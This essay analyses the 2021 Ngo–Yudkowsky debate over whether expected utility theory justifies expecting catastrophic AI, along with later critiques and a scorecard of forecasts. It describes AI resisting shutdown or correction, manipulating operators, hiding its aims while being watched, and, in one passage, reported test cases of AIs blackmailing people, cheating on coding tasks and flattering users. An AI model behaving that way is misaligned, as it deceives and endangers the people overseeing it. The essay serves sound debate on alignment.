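# Richard Ngo's objection that Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking AI alignment is hard are illegible and untested

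## The 2021 conversations and the theory in dispute

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The problem is most serious for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. People who have thought about it for years disagree widely about how hard it will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it is extremely hard and that humanity is not on course to solve it. In September and October 2021, Richard Ngo, who was more hopeful, questioned him about his reasons in a series of long text chats. Many of those reasons depended on expected utility theory, a mathematical account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and Ngo doubted that the theory could support the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from it.

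### The conversations

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, and was later a senior research fellow there, according to *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team*. Nate Soares, who moderated the conversations, was MIRI's executive director. Ngo had been a research engineer at DeepMind and then done part of a philosophy PhD. The Org's *Richard Ngo*, a third-party career listing, shows him leaving DeepMind in September 2020 and starting at OpenAI in September 2021, the month of the first chats. Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, introduced him the following March as working on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI.

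Ngo and Yudkowsky talked by text on Discord in sessions of three or four hours, while a few other researchers read along and commented. Between sessions Ngo wrote summaries of both sides, and Yudkowsky corrected them phrase by phrase, often to restore a qualification such as "by default". Soares, who chaired the discussions, shared most of Yudkowsky's outlook and wrote long restatements of it, though Ngo thanked him for well-timed interventions.

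MIRI began to publish the logs in November 2021 and, according to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), released the last of them on 28 February. The editors fixed typos, clarified a few sentences, moved some messages and withheld some names, but cut nothing of substance. The series grew to include several other researchers and topics. MIRI dates the posts that matter most for Ngo's objection as follows:

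- 5–12 September: Yudkowsky's case that alignment is hard, with Ngo's questions.
- 14 September: Ngo's challenge to the theory behind that case.
- 25 September: Ngo's written statement of his own position, with Yudkowsky's comments.
- 4 October: a last exchange, on scientific reasoning and on what an AI would have to do to prevent catastrophe.

Yudkowsky asked readers not to describe any one point in the transcripts as his main argument. He explained that he dwelt on whatever the other person got stuck on. Expected utility takes up so much of the transcripts partly because Ngo doubted it.

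### Yudkowsky's argument in steps

Ngo and Yudkowsky came at the argument from several directions, and nobody in the chats set it out from start to finish. In order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Once AGI exists and can scale to dangerous levels, there will be at best a period of three months to two years in which only a few developers have it. Before that period ends, one of them must do something that stops everybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act. His usual illustration, which he chose for its scale and does not propose to carry out, is to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which AI runs.
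2. An AI able to prevent catastrophe in this way must solve very hard problems. If the task were within human reach, people could do it today without AI, and Yudkowsky knows of no such task.
3. Solving many hard, unfamiliar problems takes a powerful search through possible actions for those whose results score highly by some standard. Yudkowsky calls this consequentialism. In this debate the word means choosing actions by predicting where they lead, and has nothing to do with the ethical theory of the same name.
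4. Training tends to produce general abilities even when developers want narrow ones. An AI that learns to drive red cars superbly will be able to drive blue cars too, because the two skills are nearly the same. Yudkowsky thinks that designing nanomachines and outwitting people also have far more in common than they appear to.
5. A plan that forces a difficult result through a world full of obstacles has to correct for whatever knocks it off course. People who try to switch the AI off, or give it a new aim, are one more thing that knocks it off course.
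6. A search of this kind works for any aim, and training does not reliably install the aim that developers had in mind. Natural selection optimised humans for genetic fitness and got creatures who want food, sex and status. So such an AI will by default steer towards outcomes we did not choose.

The words "by default" allow for safe AGI. Yudkowsky imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing simple methods that actually work, and said that anyone who had it could build a superintelligence safely. He worried that developers would have to succeed at the first dangerous attempt, without the textbook, before somebody less careful built AGI.

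Ngo tried several ways of separating the useful part of such an AI from the dangerous part. He first suggested that it could just write plans for people to read. Yudkowsky replied that the consequentialism is in the plan itself, and that a plan for reaching a chosen result is equally dangerous whether a machine or people carry it out. Ngo then imagined a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that this would be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it, but said a user could recreate the dangerous system just by entering the real situation as a hypothetical. Ngo also suggested that training could perhaps produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that if a system can design nanomachines, even 1% of its effort spent on how to kill its operators is lethal.

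Soares compared a plan that works to a laser, in which all the light lines up. He guessed that Ngo might accept most of this reasoning and still deny that the world needs plans so powerful. His guess looks right. Ngo's candidate for a pivotal act was a breakthrough in alignment research. He expected AIs to become far better than humans at understanding the world before they became far better at seeking power, and thought they could help with alignment in between. Yudkowsky considered alignment research one of the worst tasks to give an AI, since it would involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in detail. If Ngo is right about this order, Yudkowsky's account of powerful search could be correct about later systems but a poor guide to the first ones that matter.

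### Expected utility and the money pump

One could accept that hard problems need search and still think of a capable AI as a collection of habits, good at many things but with no particular goal. Yudkowsky thinks such an AI will not stay that way, and he bases this on expected utility theory.

A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one action has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 10, another has a 10% chance of an outcome worth 50, and both otherwise yield nothing. The first has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the second 0.1 × 50 = 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the first, even though the second could yield an outcome worth five times as much. If the 10% chance rose to 13%, the second action's expected utility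 would be 6.5 and the agent would switch. The arithmetic is the same whatever the agent values, whether paperclips or human happiness.

An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs are consistent enough that it can be described as maximising the expected value of a single utility function. The usual argument that coherence matters is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that leaves it strictly poorer. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap to something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, which leaves it with A again and $3 less.

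| Trade | Agent gives | Agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $1 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $2 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $3 |

The agent is back to holding A but has $3 less, and the trader can repeat the trades. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

In Yudkowsky's version, somebody pays five apples for an item on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday, then trades the two oranges for four apples. Each trade may look sensible at the time, but together they lose the person an apple. He argued that an agent that assigns inconsistent probabilities to possible futures will also lose money, because it will spend the wrong amounts on preparing for them. He cited coherence theorems, a family of mathematical results that, under various assumptions, connect avoiding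 such losses with maximising expected utility. He said people had occasionally looked for another structure with comparable support, but he knew of none.

Yudkowsky argues that the same reasoning applies to AI because training that rewards success on difficult tasks will penalise an AI whose parts work against each other, as the trades in the fruit example do. Once enough of these small failures have been corrected, the AI will behave, imperfectly, like something that maximises expected utility, even if no part of it was designed to. The most explicit version came in his discussion with Ngo on 14 September. Yudkowsky said that a large network trained until it solves lots of new problems will tend to put weights on aspects of outcomes and on possible paths through time, then multiply the two to divide limited resources between competing plans. He hedged this with "by default, usually, roughly".

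Ngo asked how much of the theory depended on an agent explicitly reasoning about utility functions, and Yudkowsky said that explicit reflection was only one possible later stage. A cat has no theory of choice, but it catches mice from many starting positions because evolution and its own past failures have tuned its brain to do so. Yudkowsky would call it a "baby" consequentialist. Ngo brought up people who refuse money for the sake of honour, or who feel a plain instinct not to kill. Yudkowsky answered that an observer may be able to see a concept like honour as helping someone towards an outcome, even when that person does not.

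The money pump argument is logically sound but much weaker as a forecast. It shows what can happen to an agent with circular preferences if a trader makes the right offers. The theorems don't establish how often training puts an AI in a comparable situation, or how close to full coherence this pushes a system somewhat above human level, which are empirical questions. Ngo argued similarly that humans depart from the ideal in many ways, so early AGIs might too, and that training might influence which ways. Yudkowsky thought the most able humans already depart from it less, citing John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped develop utility theory. He added that a pivotal act would require abilities well beyond any human's.

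Yudkowsky's evidence from outside mathematics was the Moon landing. When Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory, Yudkowsky said that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outmanoeuvring rivals on the savanna, not for rocketry, yet humans used those brains to reach the Moon. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, and a simple pattern carries over to circumstances quite unlike the ones that produced it. If so, an AI trained on one range of problems might become dangerous in another that its developers never had in mind.

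This is a striking case, but only one, and Ngo explained it differently. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, his statement of 25 September, he noted that human brains are very similar to those of chimpanzees and that the two lines diverged too recently for a major change in the underlying algorithms to be likely. He attributed most of the difference to a range of small adaptations that let humans learn from one another and build up a culture. AIs train on the products of human culture from the beginning, so he did not expect culture to give later systems a comparable leap. If he is right, the Moon landing is evidence about accumulated knowledge at least as much as about the structure of a single mind, and it lends less support to the idea that a capable AI will suddenly generalise far beyond its training.

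By then Ngo objected to Yudkowsky's use of the theory on two grounds. He thought Yudkowsky's reasons were illegible, because Yudkowsky's confidence that expected utility describes future AI rested on intuitions that he said he could not convey without "homework exercises" he did not know how to set. Other people therefore could not inspect the intuitions well enough to judge them. Ngo also thought the reasons were untested, because Yudkowsky could not point to a record of surprising predictions, derived from the theory in advance and later confirmed, that would let other people trust the intuitions without inspecting them.

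## Whether expected utility theory had predicted anything in advance

Ngo thought Yudkowsky had made this kind of mistake before. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI might overtake humans. Much of his case relied on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so gets better at making further improvements. AI later became far more capable without redesigning itself, as researchers trained large neural networks with more and more computing power. In their discussion on 8 September, Ngo said that Yudkowsky had trusted one very abstract idea too much in 2008 and was now doing the same with consequentialism. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo might have this impression because he didn't understand the abstraction.

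### The self-improvement precedent

Yudkowsky did admit that he had made a mistake in the 2008 debate. He had spent it answering Hanson, who expected slower progress, and had not asked whether reality might be even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. Hanson had thought developers would need to train AI separately for many narrow domains. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had a simpler design and was more general than Yudkowsky had expected, so on that question the outcome was further from Hanson's view than Yudkowsky had predicted.

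But he denied that the argument about self-improvement was wrong. He compared himself to a company that worries about how its app will handle a million users, then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build it. The company's ideas about serving a million users may still be sound. Yudkowsky said he had likewise made a correct argument about the wrong subject matter. He added that he had only ever offered self-improvement as the way an AGI would get far beyond human level, and that deep learning had not refuted this.

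Ngo replied that anyone who uses such an argument as a forecast is assuming that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant, and that if this assumption is false, the whole argument is incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed, and said the lesson was to state such assumptions explicitly. Ngo then said that getting from Yudkowsky's claims about consequentialism to human extinction also requires assuming that nothing else will intervene. Another surprise as big as deep learning would make this harder to believe, he argued, even if nobody could predict what the surprise would be.

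Yudkowsky thought the caveats he had already given covered this, since he had told people to hold their minds open for a "miracle" they had not thought of. Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean an event of negligible probability. When Ngo asked for a number, Yudkowsky would say only that he put the chance of a miracle saving humanity below 10%, largely because people seemed too unprepared to take advantage of one. Ngo said he was now much less confident about how far they disagreed on AI cognition.

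Ngo is right about the logic, and Yudkowsky conceded this. But the precedent is a better reason to doubt any particular story about how AI develops than to expect AI to be safe. Powerful AI unexpectedly came by an easier route than the one Yudkowsky had been defending, which should not reassure someone who already thinks there is too little time.

### What Ngo asked for and what Yudkowsky offered

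Later on 14 September, Yudkowsky complained that few people he argued with had ever used a really deep generalisation, one that keeps working in cases where its relevance isn't obvious. He and Ngo then spent most of an hour discussing how anyone could tell that expected utility theory was such a generalisation. Ngo wanted successful predictions rather than retrodictions, which derive from a theory what everybody already knew.

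Yudkowsky said that expected utility theory had rarely made predictions in advance, because people had usually reached the same conclusions earlier by common sense. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which explains human minds by the pressures that shaped them. Evolutionary psychology predicts that humans will enjoy sex, which a sceptic will say everybody knew already, but it still explains why humans enjoy sex rather than rolling down hills. Ngo agreed that most of what follows from a theory will already be known. But biologists have also derived many novel predictions from evolution, and he expected the same of any theory as powerful as Yudkowsky took expected utility to be.

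Yudkowsky next offered a prediction about how trained AIs will weigh outcomes and probabilities, which nobody could yet check. Ngo repeated that he wanted successful predictions. Yudkowsky then predicted that people will have preferences, will judge some events likelier than others, and will choose actions that they expect to get them what they prefer. For example, he said that if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for another way. He said his forecast of catastrophe relied on nothing more exotic than this.

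These predictions are true, but they are weak evidence for the forecast. Almost any account of human behaviour implies that people look for loopholes, so this hardly favours expected utility over its rivals. The forecast also requires training to produce an AI that pursues an unintended aim across very different situations and against human resistance, which is much more than wanting and planning.

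Ngo worried more generally that people who find a theory that fits the known facts well tend to overestimate how much those facts support it. He thought science had found approximately one reliable remedy, which is to make predictions that could fail. Yudkowsky replied that valid reasoning gives the same answer whenever the data arrive. He is right about probability theory. An observation that is 90% likely under one theory and 30% likely under another favours the first by three to one, whether or not anybody knew of it beforehand. But somebody has to estimate those likelihoods, and a person who already knows the result and likes the theory may well set the 90% too high. Ngo said that the point at issue was whether Yudkowsky had derived his predictions correctly. He noted that plenty of people have misapplied evolutionary psychology, and that it is hard to catch them without asking for predictions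 in advance.

Yudkowsky also argued that there was little to predict, because we have only two major cases of general optimisers, natural selection and humans, and we had seen the results of both before anyone thought about AGI. He said that one can either reason carefully about what each theory implies for these two cases, or profess humility while relying on some other theory without admitting it. But it seemed to Ngo a major omission that, with only two cases to study, nobody had used the theory to discover anything new about either.

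Ngo had a point, because although humans are one case in Yudkowsky's sense, psychologists can run as many new experiments on them as they like. Yudkowsky himself said that, with a lot more work, evolutionary psychology could yield detailed advance predictions about how strongly people want particular things. He doubted this would persuade anyone who had missed the obvious evidence. But such predictions would have been useful to Ngo, who had seen that evidence and wanted to know how far to trust the theory beyond it.

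Yudkowsky then asked whether numbers, addition and probability were deep theories too. Ngo said they were, and that all of them had led to successful novel predictions. For probability, he cited most applications of the central limit theorem, which states that the sum of many independent random quantities will, under broad conditions, approximately follow a bell curve. One can use it to predict that 10,000 tosses of a fair coin will give between about 4,900 and 5,100 heads roughly 95% of the time. Yudkowsky answered that he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility, such as those for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought this was too easy, and not very relevant to what goes on inside an AGI. Ngo called such examples better than nothing but unsatisfying, because they seemed to depend on shallower properties of the theory.

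Neither example is much help to the person who gave it. The coin prediction follows from the theorem only if the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, which mathematics cannot establish. For AGI, the corresponding assumption is that training produces something close to an expected utility maximiser, which is what Ngo doubted.

### How certain Yudkowsky claimed to be

Ngo said that people cleverer than either of them had badly misjudged how well theories fitted old data. Yudkowsky replied that he allowed for this by lowering his confidence, and that he reserved very strong confidence for detailed theories with a record of correct predictions. If this were a matter of thermodynamics, he said, he would just tell people that they were proposing a perpetual motion machine and couldn't build one, and the debate would be over. But he said only that AI looked a certain way and that people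 should watch for a miracle. He compared himself to somebody lost in a forest who guesses which way is north, and who would be wrong to walk as confidently as if he had a map. Ngo answered that he thought humanity was less lost than Yudkowsky believed, so weaknesses in the theory that implied it was lost mattered.

In this exchange Yudkowsky uses thermodynamics as an example of a certainty that his forecast lacks. On 8 September he had used it differently, complaining that when he talked people out of one perpetual motion machine, they invented a more complicated one. He also mocked the idea that an engine escapes the laws of thermodynamics because it isn't one of the Carnot engines in the textbook. A Carnot engine is an idealised heat engine, and no heat engine working between the same two temperatures can be more efficient. Between 600 and 300 kelvin the limit is 1 − 300/600, or 50%, whatever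 the engine is made of. Yudkowsky's point was that consequentialism also covers systems that look nothing like the formal model, so a cleverer design doesn't avoid it.

These uses are compatible, since a principle can be general without being certain. But the perpetual motion comparison encourages readers to dismiss alignment proposals without examining them, as physicists dismiss such machines. Yudkowsky's evidence isn't strong enough to justify this, according to his account on 14 September.

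Commenters on the published transcript discussed the efficiency limit. One said that if somebody showed them an engine that beat it, they would look for a hidden energy source before giving up thermodynamics. Another pointed out that the limit applies only to heat engines. A commenter called dxu added that the laws of thermodynamics follow from more basic facts, such as symmetries in the laws of physics, and that someone who understands why can justifiably be more confident in them than in a merely useful abstraction. This is reasonable for thermodynamics, where experiments support the basic facts too. Expected utility theory also follows from simpler assumptions about consistent preferences, but in 2021 nobody had comparable evidence that a trained AI would satisfy them.

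### Logical tools and empirical theories

Yudkowsky gave a better answer in the comments than he had in the chat. He thought Ngo was treating probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity as the same kind of thing. Gravity is an empirical theory, and people came to trust it because of successes like the prediction that Neptune existed. Yudkowsky saw probability and expected utility as logical tools, which nobody should expect to produce that kind of prediction. In his view, it would be odd to ask Newton to prove that calculus was powerful before letting him use it on the planets. He thought the sensible question was how we know that the thing we are studying is close to the abstraction. He said a full explanation would take a series of posts that he had no time to write.

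Ngo agreed that nobody needs to question calculus in this way, but thought that was because its application to mechanics is so clearly defined. Everybody knows which quantities stand for position and speed. With Yudkowsky's consequentialism, he first wanted to know whether the abstraction made enough sense to be applied at all. People can say that money flows and that economies get turbulent, but it doesn't follow that fluid dynamics applies to economies. When Yudkowsky told him that something was a prediction of the theory, Ngo felt much as he would if the investor George Soros said the same of "reflexivity", Soros's theory of how markets and beliefs about markets affect each other. The best evidence would be for Yudkowsky to explain the full abstraction, if he could. Failing that, impressive advance predictions would help Ngo to tell a crisp abstraction from an evocative metaphor, just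 as asking people to bet helps to tell real predictions from stories made up afterwards.

Ngo said he endorsed this version more than what he had said in the debate, and he dropped the word "powerful". This objection is stronger because it no longer relies on the doubtful idea that mathematics needs experimental confirmation. Ngo also accepts Yudkowsky's question about fit and asks what would count as an answer. In the chat, Ngo had asked what a human's utility function is defined over, and Yudkowsky had replied by mentioning the homework exercises he didn't know how to set. The answer matters because, if utilities attach to whole histories, even the trader in the money pump can be described as maximising utility, since the trader may simply like trading, and the theory then rules out no behaviour. To forecast anything about AI, Yudkowsky has to say which outcomes the utilities attach to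 and why training would favour those.

### Three responses from readers

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who shared much of Yudkowsky's sense that some theories generalise unusually well, tried to give Ngo the kind of prediction he wanted. His example was a bacterium, which can often turn one chemical, A, into another, B, and back again. Suppose that turning A into B uses a unit of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and that turning B back into A uses none. Making B is worthwhile only if B is worth at least as much to the cell as A and the ATP together, and turning it back is worthwhile only if A is worth at least as much as B. Both can be true only if ATP is worth nothing. Since ATP is valuable to the cell, the bacterium should suppress one of the two reactions.

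Wentworth generalised this to the cell's whole chemistry. He predicted that, at any given time, one can assign a value to every chemical such that the cell suppresses, or at least does not speed up, any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. When an organism stores something, such as fat, the store's value should be an average of what it would be worth in the environments the organism might meet, weighted by probabilities that are the same for everything it stores. Wentworth knew of no experiments on these claims, so he offered them as advance predictions. He expected some exceptions, and predicted that in those cases biologists would find the cell getting something useful for the energy it used. If they looked and found nothing, he would count that as strong evidence against the theory.

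Ngo welcomed this example and thought that collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to close the gap between Yudkowsky and other people. The prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong. Part of it is less novel than it looks, because biologists already knew of wasteful loops in metabolism and had found uses for some of them, such as producing heat. Even if the prediction were entirely correct, it would show that natural selection economises on resources, which falls short of showing that AI training produces dangerous aims. Wentworth himself distinguished coherence from consequentialism. He thought a system could have coherent utilities without steering towards outcomes, and could steer towards outcomes rather incoherently if it had resources to waste.

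Dxu complained that Ngo never explained how expected utility theory would fail if Yudkowsky was wrong about it. In dxu's view, somebody who thinks the theory doesn't apply to AGI should point to a relevant difference and argue that it undermines the conclusion, and asking why there were no advance predictions looked like an attempt at a shortcut. Ngo granted that he had no account of how the theory fails. He said most attempts at grand unifying theories are too vague even to be wrong, and that readers who accept one until somebody refutes it will also have to accept deep theories linking AGI to capitalism, symbolic logic and ethics. Another reader thought one could quickly dismiss those theories with counterexamples. Ngo doubted it, because a believer in the capitalism theory could treat an AI that kills everyone as capitalism at its most destructive.

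Dxu's complaint is a fair description of the chat, where Ngo mostly asked questions, but it is less fair to Ngo's position as a whole. He had argued that early AGIs might become very good at understanding the world well before they became good at seeking power, which is a specific way the theory could be a poor guide to the systems that matter first. The burden of proof seems to lie with whoever wants others to act on the theory.

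The last suggestion was that reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards, is expected utility theory turned into engineering, so that its successes are successes for the theory. Much of the field depends on the Bellman equation. In a simple form it is

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of being in situation s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a there, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The value of a situation is the highest total of immediate reward and expected later value that any action offers. Suppose one move gives a reward of 1 and always leads to a situation worth 5, while another gives 3 and always leads to a situation worth 2. The current situation is worth 6, so a program that had estimated 4 should raise its estimate. A program that keeps correcting its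 estimates this way can, under suitable conditions, arrive at the best possible behaviour. DeepMind used a version of this method to master Atari games.

Ngo found the example helpful but wanted to think much more before deciding how far it supported Yudkowsky. The example shows that expected utility is more than a metaphor in at least one part of AI, because every term in the equation has a definite meaning. But engineers built these programs around the equation, so the programs' success is not much evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that training on hard problems will produce roughly this structure even when nobody designs it in.

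### Later arguments about falsifiability

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in the fictional dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024). A spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money, points out that everyone who withdrew after two years got back 144% of what they put in. He calls it unscientific to predict anything else. An epistemologist replies that honest investing and fraud would both explain the payments so far, and that predicting future ones requires a theory. The spokesman then calls the fraud theory unfalsifiable, because the epistemologist can't say whether the scheme will collapse within two years. The epistemologist answers that being easy to falsify is convenient in a belief, but that true beliefs aren't always easy to falsify. If a coin is fair, the next toss has an even chance of refuting the theory that it always lands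 heads and no chance of refuting the theory that it is fair, but that is no reason to conclude that coins always land heads.

Yudkowsky applies this to people who expect superintelligent AIs to behave well because present ones do, and compares AIs' good behaviour to the early payments. A weak AI may behave well because it has no serious aims of its own, and a much stronger one may do so because it knows what its developers want to see.

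This is a good reply to anyone who simply extrapolates, but Ngo had instead asked what record of success justified so much trust in Yudkowsky's theory. The Ponzi example even supports Ngo, because people distrust guaranteed high returns after seeing many such schemes collapse, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence turn on its makers. The coin example also helps Yudkowsky less than it appears to, because a series of observations can count against a probabilistic theory if its supporters say in advance which observations it makes more likely. Ten heads in a row, for example, would be about a thousand times more likely if the coin always landed heads than if it were fair.

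In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three wrote for the AI company Mechanize, and noted that critics had told them their own work would destroy the world. They thought that a theory about the results of current training methods should make testable predictions about current AIs, and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares only ever explained the data afterwards. They did not ask for evidence from an actual hostile superintelligence.

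In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares listed cases of AIs blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, and said this was just what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues replied that these behaviours are all very human. They also argued that AIs rarely if ever plot against people in ordinary use, although the theory would most naturally predict that they would. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour tells us little about an AI's real motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies is planning to poison the office.

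The charge of unfalsifiability is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, because if the good behaviour of current AIs is evidence against the theory, then the theory is falsifiable. The criticism works better as a complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour in current AIs as support but treat good behaviour as almost uninformative. This can be legitimate, since a schemer and an honest agent may both be polite, while only the schemer would commit blackmail. But the more strongly they expect bad behaviour, the more its absence should count against their theory. The blackmail and cheating are also weak evidence for alien drives in particular, because an AI that had merely picked up human vices from its training data would do the same things.

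One reader defended Yudkowsky, in response to a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, by saying that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated the demand that only empirical evidence should count. Another defense, which predates the essay, is that if pessimists and optimists expect the same observations until AI becomes dangerous, the optimists' view is equally untestable until then. This is true, but it supports uncertainty rather than Yudkowsky's pessimism. If the evidence available beforehand cannot distinguish between the two views, someone who is nearly sure of either must be relying on the theoretical argument, and needs a reason other than that evidence to trust it.

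## The forecasts of 2021 and how they stand in December 2026

Ngo and Yudkowsky never agreed on predictions to judge expected utility theory by, but both made forecasts about AI in passing, and some of these can now be checked. The clearest result is in mathematics. On 25 September 2021 Ngo wrote that he expected AIs to become superhuman at theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research while still a long way from AGI. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, before the world ended. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

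| Forecast from 2021 | Speaker | Confidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes superhuman at theorem-proving, programming and much research while short of AGI | Ngo | Expected it | Strong support in mathematics (Williams); less clear elsewhere |
| An AI may prove the Riemann hypothesis before catastrophe | Yudkowsky | "Pretty fine" with it | Happened (Williams) |
| No AI designs protein-built nanomachinery before catastrophe | Yudkowsky | Fairly strong, no number | No AI has done so |
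| AGI kills everyone before companies commercialise self-driving cars | Yudkowsky | "Expect", later a very tentative guess | False |
| GDP stays on trend until the world ends | Yudkowsky | Expected it, but not "Confident" | Open |
| An AI can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Yudkowsky; Paul Christiano | At least 16%; under 8% | Happened in July 2025 |
| A network that solves many novel problems will weigh outcomes and probabilities | Yudkowsky | "By default, usually, roughly" | Partial support |

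### Mathematics before nanotechnology

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. Independent mathematicians checked it with several programs and confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

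This result supports Ngo's forecast better than it supports his reason for it. He had pointed out that chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding were all mastered by systems that could do almost nothing else, and he expected the trend to continue. On 4 October he explicitly predicted that "math is like go" and that AI could therefore do it shallowly, without the deep reasoning Yudkowsky associated with danger. But Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, also writes software and discusses most subjects people ask it about, whereas AlphaGo only plays Go. Claude is much closer to AGI than the systems Ngo was extrapolating from.

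The outcome doesn't favor either man's view over the other's. Yudkowsky shared Ngo's sense that mathematics is shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go, and Ngo said at the time that they weren't finding a strong disagreement. Neither gave a date, so neither would have been wrong if the hypothesis were still open today.

Yudkowsky thought the first AI able to do certain engineering tasks would be one that ends the world. One such task was designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make, which he called a different order of problem from the Riemann hypothesis. He said it was no coincidence that only nanomachinery offers a route to a pivotal act. His other example was building a system able to make two strawberries identical down to the level of cells. He thought such tasks require inventing a whole engineering discipline when nobody can run lots of detailed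 simulations that take little compute.

No AI has done either of these things. Yudkowsky's view rules out a long, safe period in which AIs have this ability, but that can't be tested until an AI has it. Ngo had not forecast that an AI would have it by now. He said that walking through the steps needed for nanotechnology made him find Yudkowsky's position more compelling and also expect AGI to take longer.

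### Self-driving cars and GDP

On 14 September Ngo asked how governments might behave in a world that had gone through a century of change in a decade. Yudkowsky replied that nothing like this would happen, and that he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. In a comment on 14 November he called this wording "incautiously put" and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that".

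Taken literally, the original statement was false when he made it, because Waymo had opened a small driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities. The softened version is much harder to fault. Somebody who would not be surprised by one outcome has said very little about the other, and a very tentative guess that turns out wrong should reduce its author's credibility only a little. The episode is perhaps more useful as evidence of how Yudkowsky talks, since a reader who took "expect" at face value would have thought his timeline much firmer than he did two months later.

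GDP came up when Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed which technologies might arrive first. Asked for a rough guess, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation, since nobody needs a regulator's permission to release them. Companies now sell these. He expected GDP to stay on its earlier trend until the world ended, because he thought regulation holds the economy back more than technology does. People already know how to build cheap houses and design vaccines quickly, he argued, so an AI that could do the same would face the same laws. He could even imagine AI reducing GDP by 5% by filing lawsuits and environmental objections automatically. In October he added that early AI would support businesses in which humans do most of the work and AI does one thing well, and that their owners would keep the profits and not try anything more ambitious.

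World output grew by roughly 3% in 2025, no faster than in the decade before the pandemic, so the forecast has held up so far. But slow adoption or an overrated AI boom would produce the same numbers, and Ngo hadn't predicted rapid growth by 2026. He did hope that AI would transform the economy over a long period before it became dangerous, and he wasn't convinced that Yudkowsky's point about regulation was a reason to expect a sudden jump.

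Yudkowsky said his model "mainly" ruled out AI reaching certain abilities and people then spending ten years perfecting, approving and adopting them until the effect showed up in GDP. When Soares suggested that he was confident there would be no such period of half-capable AI, Yudkowsky replied that his model allowed it and that he would have no right to complain if it happened. In November he decided that this understated his confidence, and said he would be "very pleasantly surprised" by five years in which people actually used AI to increase world GDP dramatically. This commits him to a prediction, but events could have contradicted it by December 2026 only if such growth had begun almost immediately after the conversation.

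### A test for GPT-3

On 4 October, Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to designing an experiment. Ngo thought AIs would be better than a "village idiot" at scientific research before they reached AGI. Even a village idiot has the general intelligence that Yudkowsky says chimpanzees lack. Since village idiots and Einstein have very similar brains, Ngo argued, it would be a strange coincidence if narrow AI surpassed the village idiot but stalled before Einstein. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected AI without much general intelligence would stall below the village idiot, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

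Ngo and Yudkowsky replaced the village idiot with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence, and Yudkowsky said GPT-3 was far below that. Ngo proposed giving such a person an economics textbook for a month, then asking both the person and GPT-3 what inflation is, whether printing money raises it, and what happens to a price when supply increases. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks. He said that in a fair match, the person would read about a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation, write their own, and be told whether these sounded real. Ngo said he wanted better answers, not imitations. Yudkowsky replied that the result would then depend on the questions, because many people at the 10th percentile could learn to multiply six-digit numbers if paid enough, and GPT-3 couldn't.

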